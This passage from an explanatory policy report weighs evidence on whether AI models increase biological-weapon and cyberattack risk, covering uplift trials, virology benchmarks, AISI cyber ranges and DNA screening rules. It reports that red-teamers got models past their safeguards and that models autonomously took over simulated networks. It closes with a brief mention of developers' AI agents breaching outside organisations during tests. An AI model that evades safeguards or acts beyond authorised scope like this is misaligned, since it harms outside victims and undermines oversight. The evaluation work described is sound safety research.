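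Amodei cited this testimony as expressing similar concerns, but his main fear was that more people would be able to carry out an attack, whereas Matheny's was that AI could help to design pathogens "much more destructive than those found in nature". A test for one danger could easily miss the other, because a model that guides beginners through known techniques might be useless to a skilled scientist trying to create something new.

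Matheny gave four reasons why threats from AI are hard for governments to manage:

- commercial companies develop the technology, often outside the national security system;
- it advances faster than policy and government organisations do;
- the experts who can assess it mostly work in the private sector;
- it lacks the signs that intelligence agencies usually rely on to tell harmless from hostile use, or accident from intent.

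None of his eight recommendations called for a licence or listed capabilities that would trigger one. He suggested that the government consider a regulatory framework based on an evaluation of AI's risks and benefits, and spend more on biosecurity and biodefence. Unlike rules about models, better defences against disease also help against natural outbreaks and attacks that don't involve AI.

Six weeks later Matheny spoke to a Senate armed services subcommittee. According to his *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the development of new cyber weapons and bioweapons "for which we don't have reliable defenses" kept him up at night. His March statement was an experienced official's judgement, and he cited no tests of what a model could do in biology to support it.

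### The first three studies

Three early studies examined the question by having people use chatbots. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023), published the month before Amodei testified, described a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In January 2024, RAND reported a larger experiment in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). At the end of that month, OpenAI reported a trial of its own model in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024).

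| Study | Participants | Time allowed | Comparison group | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues | Students without a science background | One hour | None | Chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens and gave guidance on making them |
| Mouton and colleagues | 12 teams of three, plus 3 extra teams | Seven weeks, up to 80 hours a person | 4 of the 12 teams had only the internet | Plans scored 0.22 points lower with a model, on a 9-point scale; not significant |
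| OpenAI | 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students | One session of up to five hours | Half of each group had only the internet | Accuracy 0.88 points higher for biologists and 0.25 for students, on a 10-point scale; not significant |

In an exercise at MIT, students investigated whether chatbots would help people without expertise to cause a pandemic. The chatbots' answers included advice for people who lacked the necessary laboratory skills. Soice and colleagues concluded that once scientists credibly identify a pathogen able to cause a pandemic, language models will make it accessible to many people, including some with little laboratory training.

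That conclusion goes well beyond the exercise, which showed that the chatbots of 2023 would discuss the subject and that their safeguards were weak. The students did not try to make anything. The exercise therefore supports part of Amodei's claim about the models of the time, that they would supply relevant information, but it does not show whether that information was scarce.

**RAND's red-team study.** Mouton and colleagues asked their teams to play attackers, such as a doomsday cult or a terrorist faction, and to write a plan for a biological attack. There were four scenarios. For each one, one team had the internet, another had the internet and a model the researchers called A, and a third had the internet and a different model, B. Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The researchers then combined the average score for biology,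 *b*, with the average for operations, *o*, into a measure of viability:

$\text{viability} = \sqrt{b \times o}$

This formula penalises a plan that is good in only one respect, which is appropriate because an attack fails if either half of the plan fails. One team with model A scored 4.50 for operations but 1.25 for biology. Its combined score was 2.37, compared with about 2.9 under an ordinary average.

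The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the teams with a model averaged 3.30. If the models made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 64% of the time. No plan counted as satisfactory.

But the study had so few teams that it could have missed a fairly large effect. Its published figures imply a margin of error of about one point either way, so the models might have made plans anywhere from more than a point worse to about 0.8 points better. One point is roughly the difference between a plan with "significant flaws" and one with "multiple flaws".

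The chat records suggest why the models helped so little. Model A refused many detailed questions, and one team said it had "defaulted to using Google instead". Model B answered more freely, but its users spent time checking its answers. One team was pleased with model B and said it had got the information it needed, but the team's plan scored lowest of the 12.

The three extra teams varied even more. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or AI, and they came last and third from last of all 15 despite having a model. The third was expert at getting models to ignore their safeguards, and it came first, though its score is not quite comparable because only four experts marked its plan, without the group discussion that lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues attributed its success in biology to careful reading of published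 research, not to the model, and concluded that a team's members mattered more than whether it had a model.

The two inexperienced teams did poorly, which is some evidence that the models of 2023 could not turn novices into capable attackers. The evidence is weak because there were only two such teams and no similar team worked without a model for comparison.

In its trial, OpenAI gave each person five research tasks, one for each stage from choosing an agent to releasing it. Biosecurity specialists at Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and the marking scheme, and the graders did not know who had used a model. People with GPT-4 gave somewhat more accurate and complete answers on average, but they did not finish faster or find the tasks easier. On almost every task, more people with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, a level OpenAI had chosen as a cause for concern, but again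 the differences were not statistically significant.

The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, so the model may have appeared to help them more than the students because it lacked safeguards, not because they were experts. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25.

OpenAI described the result as "at most a mild uplift". It acknowledged that it did not know how large an increase would be meaningful, and that 100 people were enough to detect only very large effects. The direction of the results should therefore count as some evidence that GPT-4 helped a little, though the results would not be very surprising if it did not help at all.

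Using ordinary sources, participants in the trial found detailed material on even quite dangerous agents more easily than OpenAI had expected. This suggests that less of the necessary knowledge was missing from the internet than people in the field had assumed. It does not refute Amodei's premise that some of it was missing, since he never said which knowledge he meant.

### The missing comparison

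The objection to the MIT exercise is that it had no internet-only group. If another class had spent the same hour with a search engine and found much the same information, the chatbots' uplift would have been zero, however alarming their answers looked. OpenAI argued that earlier findings, including the MIT exercise, its own tests of GPT-4 and Anthropic's statements, showed that models could produce dangerous information, but not that models made it easier to get. OpenAI knew of only one earlier study, RAND's, that had made the comparison with internet-only access.

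Amodei could partly answer this objection. He had said the knowledge was not on Google or in textbooks, so if Claude supplied it, users gained something they could not have found there. But this answer relies on the experts' belief about what is available online. Nobody at the hearing reported that a group of people had searched for the missing steps and failed to find them.

The comparison with the internet is also weaker when the model has safeguards. RAND's model A refused many requests, so the experiment measured what an attacker could get from a guarded product in the summer of 2023. But Amodei forecast what would happen without adequate guardrails. OpenAI's test of an unguarded GPT-4 is more relevant to a thief who has stolen the parameters, or to anyone with an open-weight model, and it showed the larger increase.

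The two studies also could not test the forecast itself. Both used models from 2023, about which Amodei had claimed only "the first, nascent signs of risk". Small, hard-to-detect effects are consistent with that description. Christopher Mouton, who led the RAND study, acknowledged this limit when its results came out. DailyAI quotes him as saying that the failure of current models "doesn't preclude the possibility that they may be able to in the future".

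### The missing laboratory

The other main criticism is that lack of information was never the main obstacle. Someone who has read how to do a laboratory procedure may still fail at it repeatedly, because much of the skill is *tacit knowledge*, which people acquire through practice and find hard to write down. On this view, a chatbot could supply every fact on Amodei's list and most of its users still could not make a weapon.

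None of the early studies tested the last step of Amodei's argument, in which better-informed people become able to carry out an attack. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought RAND had overstated its result by concluding that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, when it had studied only planning. Mouton and colleagues had themselves noted that laboratory work would probably be harder than planning. OpenAI wrote that access to information is not enough to create a biological threat, and that its trial did not test whether anyone could physically make one.

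The historical record partly supports the critics. Mouton and colleagues cite a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, of which 36, or about one in 5,800, used a biological weapon. Most of the 36 killed nobody. The researchers took this as a sign that such attacks are fundamentally difficult. But Amodei could argue from the same record that if attacks are rare because expertise is scarce, a technology that spreads expertise removes that constraint. The figures cannot show how much of the difficulty comes from missing knowledge and how much from missing skill, equipment or opportunity.

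The line between knowledge and skill is also less firm than the criticism suggests. People learn laboratory work partly from colleagues who tell them why an experiment failed, and a chatbot might do some of that. Testing whether it can requires an experiment in a real laboratory. Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024) reported in *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* that researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory had begun assessing in July 2024 how OpenAI's GPT-4o helps people with standard tasks such as growing cells. By then, a year of Amodei's two-to-three-year timeframe had passed. The importance of tacit knowledge remained in dispute. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments which rely on it could create a false sense of security.

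## How much can AI models help with biological weapons now?

By 2026, the best AI models answered practical virology questions better than most virologists, but nobody had shown that they enable beginners to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. The one large laboratory trial took place in the summer of 2025, near the start of the period for which Amodei had forecast serious danger. The models available then made no significant difference to how many novices completed the work. So far, his forecast has been more accurate about knowledge than about the ability to carry out an attack.

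### What models know

The dispute over tacit knowledge is partly about whether a model can work out why an experiment failed, as an experienced colleague would. SecureBio, a non-profit, developed the Virology Capabilities Test to measure this. The test has 322 troubleshooting questions, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. About three dozen leading experts answered portions of it in 2025 and averaged 22%. The latest models score 55% to 61%.

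Models overtook expert virologists on virology test questions in early 2025. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. On the virology questions that need no image, the top score rose more than fourfold over that period, and o3 scored about twice as high as the experts.

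Strict marking helps explain why leading experts averaged only 22%. Each question lists between 4 and 10 statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies all the correct ones. If every question had six statements, a virologist who judged each statement correctly 78% of the time would get about 22% of the questions right, because $0.78^6 \approx 0.22$. A model that was right 91% of the time would get about 57%. A moderate advantage on each judgement can therefore produce a large gap in the final scores.

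The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test measures the danger more directly, because it covers pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a score of 31% is above the median for expert biologists answering questions in their own fields. The five leading models scored within one percentage point of each other, so a legal threshold based on this test would probably apply to several models or none.

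A model's high score does not show that its users do better work, so *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models helped biology novices solve difficult problems at a computer. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47, who had a technical background and could program, typically did one longer task each. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

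People with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as people without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also scored higher than experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Most participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused, despite the models' safeguards.

This is strong evidence that models help novices answer hard questions, but a novice can paste a question into a chatbot and copy the reply without learning anything. Models working alone often beat novices who had models, so many participants did worse than if they had simply copied the model's answers. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 28%, above the experts' average but only about half of what the latest models score by themselves.

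Hindustan Times reports two further results that came out in December 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute found that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments, and two RAND scientists showed that commercially available models could assist with a difficult stage of assembling a virus's genetic material. By then it was hard to argue that models offered no more than a search engine. But these findings, like the test scores, concerned only the information that models can provide.

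### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the experiment that the early studies lacked. Most of the team worked at Active Site, another Cambridge non-profit. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet.

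Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus of a kind common in gene therapy. Three of the tasks were the core steps: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

The researchers set goals but gave no instructions. Participants had to find a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked. Those given AI access could use any frontier model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. This brought the trial close to the conditions of Amodei's forecast, which assumed no safeguards. The staff who assessed the results did not know which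 group a sample came from.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Succeeded at growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Succeeded at growing cells, the 128 who attended almost every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The team had registered completion of the core sequence in advance as the trial's main measure. Only nine people completed it, so the result is very uncertain. The true success rate with models could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter of the internet-only rate to 2.6 times that rate. When planning the trial, the team had assumed success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The work was much harder than expected, so the trial had too little statistical power to detect even a fairly large effect.

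The partial results favoured the AI models. People who had them successfully grew cells about six days sooner, and their group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps monitored. After the trial, the team combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

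If 20 of 100 beginners would succeed at such a task using only the internet, the estimate implies that about 28 would succeed if they also had a model. The interval runs from 15, which would mean that models hinder beginners, to 52. The estimated probability that models help at all is 85.5%. This analysis deserves less weight than the main result because the team chose it after seeing how few people had finished. Together, the findings suggest that the models of mid-2025 probably helped beginners a little and were unlikely to have tripled their success rate.

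That conclusion could overstate or understate the danger. A real attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and connect the steps, all of which the trial left out. But participants had only four hours of training in how to use language models, and someone more skilled might get more from them. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by AI companies, helped fund the trial. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

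As of mid-November 2026, no published laboratory trial had tested novices using models from 2026. Hong and colleagues knew of few earlier laboratory studies of any kind, and those were either short or had ten or fewer participants. The public evidence about hands-on work therefore comes mostly from models more than a year old.

### Why the tests and the trial disagree

In the summer of 2025, the same generation of models outscored virologists on written tests but made little difference in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is partly because experts write the test questions. Experts know which details matter, can describe a problem in technical terms and can spot a wrong answer, whereas a beginner whose cells are dying may not know what to ask. Some participants in the laboratory work also used the models much less than others, and 40% of those with access never uploaded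 a picture for the model to examine.

The models helped people order materials for the DNA task sooner, but not order the right ones more often, because they frequently recommended incorrect sequences and reagents. Hindustan Times reports that Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Researchers at SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. According to the summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, they found frequent incorrect advice and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

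Tacit knowledge did matter, though. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because a technique is easier to copy after watching someone do it. But more than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells without a mentor, even though this was expected to depend heavily on skills learned from one.

The trial is more reassuring if novices failed mainly because they lacked hands-on practice, since better models will help with that only slowly and the result may hold for years. If they failed because the advice was wrong, more accurate models could change the result quickly. The conversations suggest that wrong advice was a substantial part of the problem, so it would be unwise to assume that the 2025 result still applies to the models of late 2026.

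Another argument for reassurance is that a weapon requires many steps to go right. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, points out that someone with a 50% chance at each of seven steps has less than a 1% chance of completing them all, and that help with only some of the steps leaves the total very low. This is correct, but the same arithmetic can work in the other direction. If a model raised the chance of success at every step by the trial's estimate of 1.42 times, the chance of completing all seven would go from about 0.8% to about 9%:

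$(0.5 \times 1.42)^7 = 0.71^7 \approx 0.09$

If it helped with just two of the seven, the chance would only double, to about 1.6%. The danger therefore depends heavily on whether models help throughout the process or only with the parts that resemble desk work. The trial showed no such compounding across its three core tasks, but with nine successes it could easily have missed the effect.

Even a much larger uplift would increase the risk of an attack by a smaller proportion, since most people who acquire the ability have no wish to use it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a companion study that asked forecasters what a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial would imply. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is a judgement rather than a measurement,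 but a doubling would be serious given how many people a pandemic could kill.

### What the developers decided

Anthropic acted first, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3. The company's policy required them for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes measures that made the model harder to misuse and better protected its parameters against theft.

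Part of the evidence was a trial, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, while another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric. According to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said that people performed at a "significantly greater" level with Opus 4 than with Google search or earlier models.

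Anthropic had therefore measured an uplift in planning, but when it introduced the new safeguards, it acknowledged that it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. Its policy required them unless it could show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, and it could no longer confidently do so.

In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and carry out tasks, as having "High" capability in biology under its own safety framework. This was also a precaution, since OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Google strengthened its precautions that year too. Hindustan Times reports that all three companies could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons.

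By 2026, Anthropic had separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. It found that its strongest models had reached the threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons. In its June 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos 5, it judged that the model had not reached the threshold for novel weapons. This distinction resembles the difference between Amodei's concern about wider access and Matheny's concern about new pathogens.

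Anthropic also tested a 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview, with biologists who had doctorates. Those who used the model scored 0.64 on a planning exercise, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, a statistically significant difference. No plan counted as fully viable. Although this trial, too, tested only planning, it suggests that models now help experts as well as novices, which matters because experts already have the laboratory skills that novices lack.

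Outsiders have confirmed some of this. SecureBio, Justen and Britain's AI Security Institute have independently shown that models have a great deal of practical biological knowledge, and Zhang and colleagues measured a large uplift on computer-based tasks. Nobody outside the companies has shown that a model enables a novice to make a weapon, and testing that directly would be too dangerous. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) asked whether the companies' tests measured the real danger of amateurs developing weapons, and the laboratory trial later gave good grounds for their question.

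A licensing law would have covered Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 if it had applied whenever a developer could not rule out a dangerous capability, but probably not if it had required proof that the model had the capability.

### How the forecast held up

Amodei's timeline of two to three years for models to fill in all the missing knowledge ended in July 2026, and they have filled in much of it. A model that outperforms most virologists on questions about failed experiments in their own specialities offers far more than the incomplete and unreliable help he described in 2023. There is no proof that models have filled in all the missing knowledge, and the mistakes in the laboratory trial are evidence that they had not done so by the summer of 2025.

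There is only weak evidence that AI models now enable many more people to carry out a biological attack. The trial's results are consistent with either a modest increase in novices' abilities or none, and the trial tested only part of the work an attack would require.

Biological attacks were already so rare that a few years without one would be expected even if the risk had doubled, so the absence of an attack does not show whether AI has raised the risk. Developers also put safeguards in place, so the situation Amodei warned about never fully arose. He has not withdrawn the warning. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes his later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which he feared that powerful AI would give intelligence to "malicious (but otherwise average) people" and might let experts cause destruction on a larger scale.

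### Models built for biology

Most of this evidence concerns general-purpose models. Biological design models are a separate kind, trained on genetic sequences or protein structures instead of ordinary text. They produce designs for new proteins or genomes, and using those designs takes considerable expertise.

The clearest demonstration so far involved viruses that infect bacteria. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two such models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design complete genomes. Sixteen of the designs became working viruses that killed the bacterium *E. coli*. These viruses do not infect people, and skilled scientists did the laboratory work, so the result is little evidence of what a novice could do. But it makes Matheny's concern about new pathogens less speculative than it was in 2023.

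Licensing frontier models would probably not cover specialized models trained on biological data. With good data, even a fairly small model can design new viruses or toxins, so it could fall far below any threshold based on computation. Anderljung and colleagues' proposed definition of a frontier model also excludes these specialized models.

### Screening DNA orders

Governments can also intervene at the physical stage. Scientists routinely order synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers, which can check each order for sequences from dangerous pathogens and ask who the customer is. This screening works the same way whether the customer got help from a frontier model, an open-weight model or a textbook, so it covers some cases that a licence for AI developers would miss.

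In the United States, screening is now a condition of federal research funding, but no federal law requires every supplier to screen orders. The White House issued its first screening framework in April 2024 (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). A May 2025 executive order directed agencies to revise or replace it. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027.

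NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main requirements. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must:

- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
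- verify their customers and report suspicious orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

A researcher who breaks the rules can immediately lose funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against their institution. The 2024 framework relied largely on suppliers' own assurances, but NIST will now test the suppliers and their screening software.

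Certification resembles a licence, but a supplier without it may still sell to private laboratories, companies and individuals, and someone planning an attack is unlikely to buy with federal grant money. Many suppliers may screen all their customers anyway, since they will need a screening system for some of them, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for one.

Biosecurity experts welcomed the policy with reservations, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said the policy would make DNA harder to misuse, but thought the minimum length for screening would let people get around it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that it did not cover the many benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford called mandatory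 verification real progress but was unsure whether NIST would get the money for the work.

AI may also make the screening of DNA orders less reliable. Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that most systems compare orders with databases of known pathogens and toxins. A design model might produce a sequence that doesn't resemble those in the databases but has the same dangerous function. He wants better screening technology and a legal duty to use it.

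In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of DNA manufacturers, signed an open letter asking Congress to make DNA synthesis screening mandatory (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes the signatories). The measure is worthwhile, but the AI companies have an interest in it because it puts the main burden on another industry.

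Two bills in Congress would extend the duty beyond federally funded research. Senator Tom Cotton introduced S. 3741 in January 2026. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require suppliers to screen both orders and customers, as summarised in Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The House bill, H.R. 10197, went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce when it was introduced in August, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)*. Neither had become law by mid-November 2026, and both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in January 2027.

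## What was the cyber case, and what can AI models do in cyberattacks now?

The cyber case that senators heard in 2023 was a few sentences of suspicion, with no test results to support it. By the spring of 2026, AI models could take over a small simulated company network from start to finish without human help, a job that would take an expert about 20 hours. This is more direct evidence than anyone has for biology, because the models carried out the attack themselves rather than just answering questions about it. But nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result is much weaker evidence about well-protected targets.

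### What senators heard in 2023

In his written testimony for the July hearing, Amodei said little about cyber misuse. He wrote that Anthropic suspected "similar misuse may be possible" in the cyber, chemical and nuclear fields. He also listed cybersecurity among the areas where he feared large-scale misuse, and said that tests for national security risks, including misuse of "cybersystems", should have top priority. He was asking for cyber tests before he had evidence of a cyber danger, which is reasonable because developers would find such evidence by testing.

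Gary Marcus was more worried about the systems of the time. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he said in his opening statement in May that Auto-GPT, the program that let a language model act on the internet, might have "drastic and difficult-to-predict security consequences". When Blumenthal raised Auto-GPT in July, Amodei replied that such systems were "not particularly effective at that yet". Amodei saw no great danger from them at the time, but said they might be an early sign of what was to come.

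Amodei's assessment of the systems available in 2023 was probably more accurate. Two years before its April 2026 tests, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best models could barely complete cyber tasks meant for beginners. Both men were right that programs like Auto-GPT would matter more as models improved.

Marcus also told Booker that the country probably lacked the tools to detect a widespread rise in cybercrime. This is a problem for any law triggered by signs of harm, because officials can't tell whether AI has made attacks more common unless they know how common attacks were before.

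Bengio was discussing open-weight models when he said that, as systems improved, bad actors would not need strong expertise, "whether it's in bioweapons or cybersecurity", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the July hearing. He said they would not need huge amounts of computing power either. This extended Amodei's argument about biology to cyberattacks, but Bengio gave no cyber example.

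Russell wanted a switch to shut down any system that broke into other computers. He also proposed a defence that did not depend on controlling AI models, in which computers would refuse to run a program without proof that it was safe. Ordinary computers run almost any program unless security software recognises it as harmful. If Russell's defence worked, it would protect people even from attackers who had evaded every licensing rule. It would also require rebuilding much of the world's software, and he did not say who would do this.

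Altman left cyberattacks out when Ossoff asked him which capabilities should require a licence, but he mentioned them to reporters the same day. When Fox News (2023) asked him for an example of "scary AI", he named an AI that could design novel pathogens and "an AI that could hack into computer systems". His answer to Ossoff had also included biology, but with persuasion instead of hacking. A lawmaker would have struggled to turn the hacking example into a licensing trigger, since people already used ordinary software to automate parts of hacking. Altman did not say which systems a model would have to break into, or how much human help it could have.

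### The 32-step test

AISI, part of the British government, has tested models' cyber skills since 2023. Its simpler tests are "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. A data analyst with little security knowledge might manage the easiest tasks, while the hardest usually require more than ten years' experience. No model could complete any expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

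Each of these challenges tests a single skill, but a real attack on an organisation may involve dozens of steps across many machines. A *cyber range* is a simulated network that tests whether a model can carry out such steps in sequence. Experts build weaknesses into the network so that an attacker must exploit one to reach the next.

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company. The network has about 20 machines in four separate sections. The model starts with access to the network, explores it, and tries to gain full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment.

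The table shows how often four models completed each range.

| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 0 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested (April 2026) | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version (May 2026) | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, and the first version of Mythos Preview completed 22. Three of Mythos Preview's ten attempts completed all 32, so the other seven must have averaged about 18 steps, just over half.

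Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model that completes the range in 3 of 10 attempts could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and one that completes it in 6 could have a rate from about 26% to 88%. These intervals overlap so much that the results do not prove the newer version of Mythos Preview was better at The Last Ones. Its success on Cooling Tower is stronger evidence of improvement, because no model had completed that range before.

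The improvement came from a later version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, points out that large gains do not always require a new release. An official who had approved Mythos Preview based on the first test would have been relying on an outdated result within weeks.

A cyber range also has advantages over a written exam as evidence of danger. In biology, models outscored virologists on test questions in 2025 but made little difference to how well beginners did in a laboratory. A cyber range avoids this gap between test scores and practical results, because the model types the commands itself and is tested on whether it gains control of the network.

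### What "80% reliability" means

AISI uses its shorter tasks, rather than the ranges, to measure how fast models are improving. Each task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. For more than a third of the tasks, this length comes from experts' actual times, and the rest are estimates. AISI then uses a model's success rates across all the tasks to calculate its *time horizon* at 80% reliability, which is the length of task the model would complete 80% of the time.

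Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. This means it would complete about 80% of tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if they resembled the ones in AISI's tests. The model's own working time may be different. Real attacks of that length would not necessarily succeed at the same rate.

Whether 80% is a demanding standard depends on what an attacker is doing. An attacker who has to complete five such tasks in a row, with one attempt at each, would succeed about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). An attacker who can keep trying needs a much lower success rate. For example, a model that takes over a network in 3 attempts out of 10 has about an 83% chance of doing so at least once in five attempts ($1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$), if each attempt is independent and nobody notices the failures.

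In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The difference is larger than it may sound. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows in a year by a factor of:

$2^{12/d}$

This comes to about 2.8 for a doubling time of eight months and 5.9 for 4.7 months.

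Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI had six tasks that it expected to take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, going from a 16-minute horizon to an eight-hour one should take about 23 months, but Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about six months after releasing Sonnet 4.5. Six tasks are not enough to show that Mythos Preview's horizon was eight hours, but its results were clearly far above the trend. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

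The longest task in the set takes 12 hours, so these tests can no longer measure how much more the best models could do. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words) to compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, the success rates are so high that it cannot calculate a time horizon. The published figures therefore understate what an attacker using more tokens could achieve.

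Other weaknesses could bias the estimates in either direction. AISI timed few human experts on the six longest tasks, and different experts might have been faster or slower. The trend is also based on a small number of models, although leaving out any one of them keeps the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's separate tests of software engineering, a broader but related skill, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. The exact rate is uncertain, but the estimates would have to be very wrong for progress to be slow.

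### Networks without defenders

The main objection to the range results is that the simulated networks lack active defenses. A large company may have staff who watch for intruders and software that blocks suspicious programs, but AISI's ranges have neither. Models also face no penalty for setting off security alerts, so they have no need to avoid detection.

This matters especially for repeated attempts. The first Mythos Preview's seven failures on a range did not make its three successes any harder, but a first failure on a real network might alert a security team, which could change the passwords and remove the weakness before the second attempt. The 83% chance of succeeding within five attempts would then be a large overestimate.

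On the ranges, the model also starts with access to the network, whereas a real attacker has to get in first, perhaps by stealing an employee's password.

AISI accepted these limits. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once it had access to the network, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The finding still covers many possible victims. A small business or a local clinic may have nobody watching its network at night, so the range may be fairly realistic for them.

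Some features of the tests make the models look weaker than they are. Each attempt on a range could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit. AISI expects a higher limit to produce better results. It is also building ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to intruders, partly because undefended ranges will soon be so easy that they can't show which of the best models is more capable.

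Until those results are available, the best evidence of what AI models can do against defended networks comes from real intrusions, including some in 2026 in which developers' own AI agents breached outside organisations during tests.

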